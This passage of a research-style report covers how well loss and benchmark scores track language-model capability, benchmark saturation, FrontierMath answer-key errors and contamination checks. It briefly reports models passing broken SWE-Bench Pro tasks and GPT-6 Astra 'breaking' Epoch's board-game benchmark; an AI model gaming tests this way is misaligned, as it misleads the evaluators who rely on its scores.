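These experiments used a single mix of training data, whereas *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) changed one factor at a time. For each of over 6,000 saved copies of models, it compared the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the right answers to benchmark questions. The models included Llama models, which use the standard transformer architecture, and Mamba models, which replace the transformer's attention mechanism with a running summary of the text so far.

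Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the architecture or tokenizer generally moved it only slightly, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings hardly moved it at all. The table gives results for models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training.

| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five benchmarks |
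|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value) and on C4 (a broader web collection) have the same loss on ordinary text, 3.58, but their benchmark results differ widely. A developer choosing by text loss would have picked the Pile, which gave clearly worse benchmark results than FineWeb-Edu. Much of that difference comes from MMLU, where the Mamba model's loss was 2.14 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 4.51 after training on the Pile.

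Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the underlying regularity the perplexity–capability correspondence. They hold that models pretrained on the same data and with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, whatever their size, architecture, tokenizer or training settings. On this account, the data determines a curve that links loss to capability, and a model's loss determines its position on that curve. The curve need not be smooth, and capability need not always rise as loss falls, so researchers can't use the correspondence to predict capability at losses they haven't yet observed. The MMLU threshold is consistent with the correspondence, because models with equal losses above 2.2 were equally bad at MMLU.

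The evidence for the correspondence comes mostly from small models. Equal loss on right answers is also a weaker finding than equal accuracy. For example, Mamba followed its curve on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, but never did better than chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found some models that did not fit the expected line. They suspect the cause is weight tying, in which a network uses the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them.

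### Seven Korean models

An earlier experiment shows that perplexity can be badly misleading when models are trained on different data. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model similar to GPT-3, on seven different bodies of text. Each version had 1.3 billion parameters and the same vocabulary. They measured the models' perplexity on the same 70,000 passages, drawn equally from all seven sources, and then gave them few-shot tests, in which the prompt contains solved examples of the task.

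| Training text | Perplexity | Film-review sentiment (% correct) | Reading comprehension (% exact match) | News topics (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 152 | 83.5 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| Online communities | 171 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| Question-and-answer site | 188 | 54.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| Comment threads | 225 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 36.2 |
| Five public datasets | 226 | 69.9 | 30.2 | 43.3 |
| News | 235 | 50.7 | 0.1 | 14.4 |
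| Encyclopedias | 549 | 53.8 | 0.7 | 28.0 |

The model trained on online communities had the second-best perplexity but got 3% of the reading questions right, and its sentiment score was not far above the 50% that comes from always giving the same answer. The model trained on the five public datasets had much worse perplexity and less than a tenth as much training text, but it got 30% of the reading questions right.

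Perplexity was of some use here, since the blog model had the lowest perplexity and came first on all three tests in the table. The question-and-answer model beat it on another test, translation from Korean into English. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between low perplexity and a high score is 0.68 for sentiment, 0.61 for reading and 0.07 for news topics. With so few models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero. But within a single training run on the full collection, perplexity and few-shot scores improved together, as one would expect from the correspondence.

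Few-shot scores also exaggerated the differences between the models. The gaps were much smaller when Shin and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models on the tasks. The weaker models probably struggled more with learning a task from examples in a prompt than with a lack of Korean knowledge.

The choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. At the same loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, but at the same loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did better. Frontier companies each train on their own data, so no text is neutral for ranking their models by loss.

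### How often tasks follow the loss

Lourie and colleagues also went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and asked how many improved predictably as loss fell. The test was whether scores stayed close to a simple curve,

y = a × e^(cx) + b,

where x measures validation loss, y is the task score and the other letters are constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, passed. On the other 28, scores were too noisy to use, showed no trend, got worse as loss improved, changed direction or jumped suddenly.

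The same task could also show different trends in different studies. A second study, with models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters, included ten of the tasks, and the trends clearly differed for three. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first study, which gave models fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the second. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study found no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

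The 39% figure measures how often a researcher could extrapolate from small models to larger ones, which requires more than a correspondence between loss and scores. A task with a threshold like MMLU's would fail this test even if models with equal loss always had equal scores. Some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for the models. Tasks on which scores fall as loss improves are a more serious problem for using loss as a general measure of capability. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, so the share could be different elsewhere.

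### A worse loss and a better fine-tuned model

Keeping the data fixed doesn't solve every problem, because developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) examined how well models learn from further training. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, and developers often set it to 0.1. The researchers pretrained Llama-2 models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion, using a range of weight decay values, and then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks.

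The experiments covered five groups of models. Models within a group had the same architecture, size and amount of data, but different weight decay. In four groups, the best average reasoning score after fine-tuning came from a higher weight decay than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. The two smaller Llama-2 models, for example, had their lowest loss at a weight decay of 0.5 but did best after fine-tuning at 1.0. The clearest case was the OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the usual compute-optimal amount. Its loss was 2.6088 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0. Perplexity was about 10% higher at 1.0 than at 0.1, yet the models trained at 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the one trained at 0.1.

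Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that weight decay made no difference, but they tested only values of 0.033 and 0.1 and didn't fine-tune their models. The two results are compatible if the correspondence applies to what a pretrained model can already do but not to how readily it will learn. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay gives a model better-organized internal representations and reduces overfitting to its training data, but they haven't shown that either effect causes the improvement.

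Lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning, and no group had more than ten models. Han and colleagues also accept that for very large models, or ones trained for far longer, a much lower loss may matter more than the ability to adapt. Their experiment does show that the model with the lowest loss is not necessarily the best one to fine-tune.

### Why post-training can raise perplexity

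A model has the lowest possible loss when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the text. Suppose that when people online ask for the capital of Australia, 60% of the replies are "Canberra", 30% are "Sydney" and 10% are something else. A model that reproduces these proportions has a loss of 0.90 on the replies, or a perplexity of 2.5. Post-training might teach it to give "Canberra" 98%, "Sydney" 1% and everything else 1%. Its loss on the same replies rises to 1.85 and its perplexity to 6.4. The second model is far more useful to someone who wants to know the capital, but its loss is higher because it no longer gives wrong answers as often as the people who wrote the replies.

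Ordinary documents contain factual errors, insults, digressions and abrupt endings, and a model trained to be an accurate, polite assistant gives these less probability than they have in real text. In *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, did very well on benchmarks and at writing long texts but had become worse at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents. Li and colleagues suggest that such models follow an implicit plan for the whole answer, which would help keep a long text coherent but would also rule out many directions that someone else's text might take.

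Perplexity falls, however, when researchers measure it on the model's own output. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports this for Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on a set of toxic prompts. The perplexity of its own answers was 7.10 before post-training, 6.32 after fine-tuning on examples, and 6.25 or 6.15 after further training on human preferences, depending on the method. The model had narrowed the range of things it was likely to write. A perplexity figure for a chat model is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state whose text they scored.

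This narrowing can make a model's probabilities less accurate. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, meaning that continuations they give a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time, but *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns that post-training can destroy this property. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predict human behavior, using the same kind of penalty as pretraining loss. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison, although the average difference was small. Across generations of Qwen models, the base models improved at this task, and the gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions widened. The higher loss after post-training can reflect a real decline in a model's ability to simulate people or estimate how common an opinion is.

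Pretraining loss is even less suited to reasoning models. It measures how well a model predicts existing text, one token at a time. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of its own before it answers, and the loss doesn't measure how well it uses them. Outsiders usually can't compute a closed model's loss anyway, because they would need the probability it assigns to every token of a text they choose.

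### Where loss still works

Researchers who develop pretraining methods still rely on loss, mostly with good reason. They compare models trained on the same data, before any post-training, and often want to detect improvements too small to show up in benchmark scores.

In 2026, Lourie and colleagues revisited whether transformers should have normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range, before or after each main component. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on placing them before. The researchers trained hundreds of small models, which was practical because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. They first checked that both designs fell on the same curve when they plotted task accuracy against loss, so that the design with the lower loss for a given amount of compute would also be the more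 capable one. Placing the layers before each component worked better at the sizes they tested. They put less trust in extrapolations to much larger models, which changed with the assumptions behind the fit.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) uses loss to find the best way to train on a limited supply of text. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained repeatedly on the same billion tokens. Processing 64 sequences per training step instead of 512 lowered the validation loss from 3.124 to 2.977, and further changes to the training recipe lowered it to 2.946. The data stayed the same, so most of the conditions for trusting loss were met. But the recipe's changes included weight tying and extra weight decay. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that weight tying shifts the link between loss and ability, and Han and colleagues found that when choosing weight decay,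 the lowest loss can be a poor guide to results after fine-tuning. The new recipe also improved bits per byte on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Fine-tuning the models would be a useful further check.

Loss on some text predicts benchmark scores better than loss on other text, and researchers can use this difference to choose training data. Thrush and colleagues measured the losses of 90 public models on pages from tens of thousands of websites. For each site, they calculated how strongly low loss correlated with high benchmark scores, then trained new models on text from the sites with the strongest correlations. At 160 million parameters, these models beat models trained on data from a popular automatic selection method on all eight benchmarks, and roughly matched those trained on data from the best hand-built filter. In later tests with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 22 benchmarks,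 the method beat that filter when both started from lightly processed web text, and did about as well when the text had already been heavily filtered.

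## Benchmarks whose top scores can no longer be told apart

Outsiders usually can't compute a closed model's loss, but they can test the model, so benchmark scores became the usual way to compare frontier models. A benchmark is only useful for this while the best models get different scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected the top scores on 60 language benchmarks and found that they were close together on nearly half of them.

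### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are this close but not near the maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. Reaching the human score doesn't count as saturation, because models that have all passed it can still have clearly different scores.

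Stagnation can end without any change to the test. Several models may score about 30% because they all lack the same skill, and a new way of building models can spread the scores out again. In their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which models did badly until developers began training them to reason at length. Better models can't spread out the scores on a saturated benchmark, so someone has to write a harder one.

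### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure crowding at the top with an index, S. Write s₁ for the best model's score and s₅ for the fifth-best, both as fractions. Then

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²),

where m is the effective number of questions. SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly how much the gap would vary if the designers drew new questions of the same kind. S is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap outgrows the noise. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

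The usual choice for m is n, the actual number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n instead. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With m = n, the largest ones would have such small standard errors that they would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

This choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 89%. Using the square root treats the benchmark as having about 32 questions, which gives a standard error of 7.4 percentage points, an R of 0.41 and an S of 0.85, which is high saturation. Using all 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 1.3 points, an R of 2.29 and an S of about 0.005, which is in the lowest of the five bands. R is then also above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

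The same thing happens with real benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues published S for the five benchmarks below, and the last column shows what their formula gives when every question is counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | S with m = √n | S with m = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
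| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The test seems almost completely saturated, yet S falls to 0.14 when every question is counted. R is then 1.4, so the gap still isn't statistically significant. S is low because the cut-off is strict, as S reaches 0.7 only when the gap is less than 0.6 standard errors. The large standard error that Akhtar and colleagues use partly offsets this strictness.

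Akhtar and colleagues also checked how much their settings affected the results. Counting every question gave a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original index, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. Ignoring the number of questions gave a correlation of 0.88 and kept 23.3% in the same band. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth kept 48.3%. They point out that most of the benchmarks that changed band moved only to a neighboring one. The index is therefore fairly reliable for ranking benchmarks by how crowded their top scores are, but not for counting how many are saturated. Counting every question can only lower S, so that setting would give a lower number of saturated benchmarks.

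The uncertainty is probably somewhere between the two versions. Scores also vary with the test set-up, which the formula leaves out. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, depending on the configuration. That range is wider than the 4.8 points separating the top five models on the test in Akhtar and colleagues' data, which supports using a larger standard error. But the formula also treats the models as if each had answered a separate sample of questions. They answer the same ones, so an easy selection raises both scores and mostly cancels out of the gap, which supports using a smaller standard error.

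S also doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at it. LiveBench, whose designers regularly update its questions, has the highest S in the table even though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that LiveBench has stagnated, so a count based on S can include benchmarks that aren't saturated by the paper's own definition.

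### What the 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues chose 60 text-only benchmarks, mainly from the reports that large developers publish with their models. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The average S was 0.51 for those up to two years old, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for those over five years old. Even in the youngest group, 42.9% had high saturation, compared with 54.5% in the oldest. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent factors when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed all the properties together. They suspect that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test. Another likely reason is that designers wrote the older tests for weaker models.

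The other consistent factor was the number of questions: larger benchmarks were less saturated. More questions make smaller differences detectable, but this result also follows partly from how the index is defined. If the benchmark in the earlier example had 16,000 questions instead of 1,000, S would fall from 0.85 to 0.51 even if the scores stayed the same.

Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between public and private tests, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 tests were private. If private tests saturated half as often as public ones, about one of the four would be saturated instead of two. That difference is too small to detect reliably, so the study can't rule out a large benefit from secrecy. The comparison of answer formats is more informative because it includes 28 benchmarks with fixed answer choices and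 31 with open-ended answers. Saturation was similar in both groups. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones but were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age.

### Why the ceiling is often below 100%

Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as errors in the answer key, ambiguous questions or test items that had leaked into training data. Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a good model can reach. If 6% of the key is wrong, a model that is always right scores 94%. Ambiguous questions have a similar effect when the model chooses a reasonable interpretation that the question's writer didn't intend. When another model grades the answers, its mistakes can lower the highest possible score further.

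A reader who doesn't know about these errors will think that a model at 93% still has room to improve. Scores above the true ceiling are worse, because a model can only get them by matching errors in the answer key, much as frontier models passed broken tasks on SWE-Bench Pro.

Benchmark designers can badly underestimate how many of their problems contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. At its release, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In 2026 OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch began an audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. The audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch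 corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The errors had hidden some of the models' progress. After the changes, scores rose across the board, but models largely kept their ranking, as Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) notes.

Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that reduces this work by looking for questions with an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. For instance, a question that strong models fail and weak models pass may have a wrong answer key. A language model reviews the suspicious questions first, and then experts do. Across nine popular benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method ranked as most suspicious were flawed.

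### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because older mathematics tests could barely separate the leading models. Those models scored under 2% on FrontierMath. In July 2025 Epoch added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically by condensing several weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4 when it launched, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

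GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the corrected version, which has 41 private problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41, a result covered in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

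The corrections explain part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. Epoch had found errors in 19 of the original 50 problems. If all 19 had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was therefore closer to the ceiling than it looked. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise, because the best models at launch had solved very few of the problems without errors.

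Tier 4 saturated quickly even though most of its problems were private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, which makes it harder to tell from Tier 4 whether keeping a test private slows saturation. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI and only 25% of those it had shared. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though it is the opposite of what one would expect if access had raised the score.

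When Epoch called Tier 4 saturated, it meant that models had run out of problems to solve. Akhtar and colleagues' index instead measures how close together the top scores are. For the three scores on the corrected version, with the third-best model used in place of the fifth, the formula gives an S of about 0.44. That is only moderate saturation, because Astra was well ahead of the other two. Tier 4 can still show that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model much better than Astra could solve only one more problem. Anyone monitoring a benchmark therefore needs to check both the gaps between the top scores and the room left above the best one.

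### When a full score means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues don't regard saturation as bad in itself. Scores near the ceiling of a valid benchmark for a clearly defined ability can mean that models have mastered that ability. But high scores can also occur because a test has too few questions, or too narrow a selection, to reveal the remaining weaknesses. New questions of the same kind help distinguish these cases, as do separate scores for each sub-skill, because a high average can hide a sub-skill that models are bad at.

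Good evidence suggests that the Tier 4 scores reflect real mastery. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Models also did well on new problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten such problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model, solved nine. Together, the five systems solved all ten.

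This is mastery of finding correct answers to research problems that have already been solved, which is narrower than mastery of mathematical research. First Proof's reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Open problems are harder still. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 problems from the list of conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3% and the other models solved none.

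A few persistent errors don't disprove mastery. GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one GSM8K question wrong in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). It is something of a trick question that people get wrong too, so missing it doesn't show that the model can't do school mathematics.

### What a full score can't rule out

When a model passes the easy half of a test and fails the hard half, people learn roughly where its ability ends, but a model that passes everything gives them only a lower bound on its ability.

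Upper bounds on what a model can do matter most for safety. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies under which they justify releasing a model partly by showing that it can't do certain dangerous things. A low score on a relevant test can be evidence of this. A full score gives no such evidence, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because the test may be much easier than the real task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI can no longer use that test to show what the model can't do.

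A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued in early 2026 that fixed benchmarks were becoming useless for ruling out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The researcher expected that, if progress continued at the same rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier would rule them out by mid-2027. METR's own task suite was already close to its limit. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which reached the top of the tests it had used to rule out a higher risk level for earlier models. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher there, and they said no.

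Harder tests would help, but they cost more and take longer to make. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA had cost about $100,000. METR has to time skilled people on its tasks, so longer tasks need more paid hours. The METR researcher gave the example of 50 new 32-hour tasks, each attempted by two people, which would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. The researcher thought this could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. That is over $300 an hour, so the estimate assumes expensive specialists or substantial overheads. Even at a third of that rate, the human attempts alone would cost about three times as much as GPQA. Time may limit new tests more than money does, because models can saturate a test before its designers finish it.

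The alternatives to benchmarks also have problems. Researchers can run experiments on how much AI helps people with a real task, but these take months. They can survey experts, who may know little about the newest models, or the developer's own staff, whom outsiders may not trust. Independent auditors with access to a company's internal information could publish summaries of the risks, though this works only if the public trusts the auditors.

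Low scores don't give a firm upper bound either, because they depend on how much the testers spend. Astra scored 3% on the Erdős problems working alone at $300 a problem. By then, AI had already disproved a well-known conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, and a mathematician had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the cost of such results and the amount of human guidance behind them often remain undisclosed. A low score therefore shows only what a model can do under the test's conditions, and someone with more money or expertise may get much further with the same model.

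### Tests that still have room

Epoch argued in May 2026 that the usual design for a reasoning benchmark was obsolete. That design uses text-only tasks that experts can do within hours, that a computer can easily grade, and on which human experts outperform models. Epoch recommended giving up at least one of these features and saw plenty of room for such tests.

Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to name the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that by October, models had become much better at a furniture-assembly test.

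Epoch suggested testing models on longer tasks, such as long series of games in which a player has to learn from experience, and large software projects like writing a compiler as good as the ones people use. Claude Mythos had already scored 80% on one test of keeping track of a very long text, on which no earlier model had reached 40%. Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch's board-game benchmark, so games don't guarantee a lasting test either.

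For answers that are hard to grade, Epoch proposed using the ways people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' solutions. An AI system could also submit a paper to a conference or a story to a competition.

Benchmarks can also use tasks beyond human ability. These include open mathematics problems, as long as a computer can check a proposed solution, and tasks in which a result can keep improving, such as making a numerical program run faster. For the second kind, people's best result is only a reference point, and models can pass it and still have room to improve. The drawback of open problems is that once a solution is published, later models may have seen it in training.

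Of these options, expert grading most clearly requires new work each time. For First Proof's October round, thirty reviewers met for two days to grade at most 50 solutions, while running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36. The reviewers' grades did show room for improvement that a count of correct answers would have missed. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its responses received negative average scores for how they were written.

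## Scores that rise without a matching rise in ability

Writing new questions, as First Proof does, also guards against scores that exaggerate what a model can do because something other than ability has raised them. This can happen even when a score is well below the ceiling.

The best-known cause is contamination, in which a model trained on the test questions can recall answers it would otherwise have to work out. Developers can also steer their work toward a benchmark without training on its questions, by choosing between versions of a model by their scores or by collecting training data that resembles the test. They can also test an unchanged model several times and publish only the best result.

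Different tests reveal these causes. If a developer published a lucky run, testing the same model again on the same questions will usually give a lower score. If the model memorized answers, its score will hold up on a second run but drop on new questions of the same kind. Steering is harder to detect because a model trained on many school word problems may do well on new word problems too, and lose its advantage only on other kinds of mathematics.

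### How a fresh test works

To check for memorized answers, researchers write a new test as similar to the original as possible and run many models on both under identical settings. They repeat the original procedure, using the same sources and giving the same instructions to the people who write or label the questions. They then match the difficulty, and check the match by giving both tests to people, or to models too old to have seen the original. They usually keep the new questions private so they can repeat the comparison later, although Akhtar and colleagues detected no effect of secrecy on saturation.

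Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts. Written for accuracy, the split is

A_old − A_new = (A_old − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_new),

where A_D is the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of questions like the old ones, and A_D′ is the same for the new ones. The first bracket is the inflation that researchers are looking for, the second is a difference in difficulty between the tests, and the third is the luck of the draw. With 10,000 questions, luck rarely shifts a score by more than a percentage point. But nobody can tell inflation from a difference in difficulty by looking at a single model.

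Comparing many models helps show whether tuning on a test has inflated scores. Later models come after more years of tuning on that test, so if the scores are inflated, theirs should drop the most on new questions.

### ImageNet

Recht and colleagues used this method on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They took new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid at least ten workers per photograph to judge whether it showed a given object. They then selected 10,000 photographs so that workers recognized the objects at the same rate as in the original test.

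All the models did worse, generally by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues equate the loss with about five years of progress. However, the models stayed in almost the same order, and the better ones lost slightly less. In percentage points, the relationship was roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so a gain of 10 points on the old photographs meant a gain of about 11 on the new ones. Between AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, and the best model in the study, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old test and by 28.2 on the new one.

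Tuning would have produced the opposite pattern, which suggests that the new photographs were harder. Recht and colleagues found that small changes in how photographs were selected were enough to make them harder. When they picked the photographs that the most workers had recognized, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the matched photographs' extra difficulty to noise in the ratings used to match them. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognizable a photograph is. Flickr's search results contain many unclear photographs, so a high rating there is often luck. ImageNet's photographs had already been through one selection, so their ratings were more often accurate. This is another case of regressional Goodhart, in the construction of a test.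 When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph, the average recognition rate was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for the noise, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

The ImageNet replication is therefore strong evidence about how models rank, but poor evidence about how much their scores were inflated. Treating the whole drop in accuracy as inflation would overstate it at least threefold.

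### GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did the same for GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Writers at the data company Scale AI produced 2,108 new problems without AI help, and reviews and matching reduced these to the 1,205 problems in GSM1k.

The difficulty checks were better than in the ImageNet study. When 19 people tried to pick out one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

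Several families of models did worse on the new problems, including Phi and Mistral, whose scores dropped at almost every size and version. The worst-affected models in the study lost up to 8%. Frontier models' scores hardly changed, and Claude models did slightly better on the new problems, which may have been a little easier. Unlike on ImageNet, the inflation varied between families, so it could change the models' ranking. A Phi model that tied with a Claude model on GSM8K would probably have scored lower than it on GSM1k. The affected models still had real ability, since Phi-2 lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

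The frontier models' results may be due to more careful filtering of their training data, or the models may be able to solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model alone.

Contamination doesn't fully explain the inflated scores in the study. Models with larger drops tended to give the text of GSM8K a higher probability, as one would expect if they had memorized it, but the correlation was modest. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the most inflated scores, gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model, which its developers trained on synthetic data, leaked the correct chains of reasoning. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training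 data but showed hardly any inflation.

### Forty-seven public models

Xiao and Cheng (2026) reached a similar conclusion about rankings in a larger comparison, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They reanalyzed results for 47 models on four benchmarks, each in an original, a paraphrased and a newly generated version. The rank correlation between the original and paraphrased versions was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 with newly generated questions, although for HellaSwag by itself it was 0.862.

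The method can detect cheating. Xiao and Cheng also report results for models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of them dropped 17 places on GSM8K when the models were scored on paraphrased questions instead. This check missed models trained on the paraphrases, which only the newly generated questions exposed. Among the 47 public models, only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark combinations showed clear inflation relative to the other models on both checks.

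The 0.997 does not necessarily hold for today's frontier models, though. The 47 models are older, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and they differ so much in ability that substantial inflation could leave their ranking nearly unchanged. The method also can't detect inflation that all models share. Xiao and Cheng warn that reinforcement learning can hide memorization in reasoning models from this kind of check.

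### SWE-bench Verified

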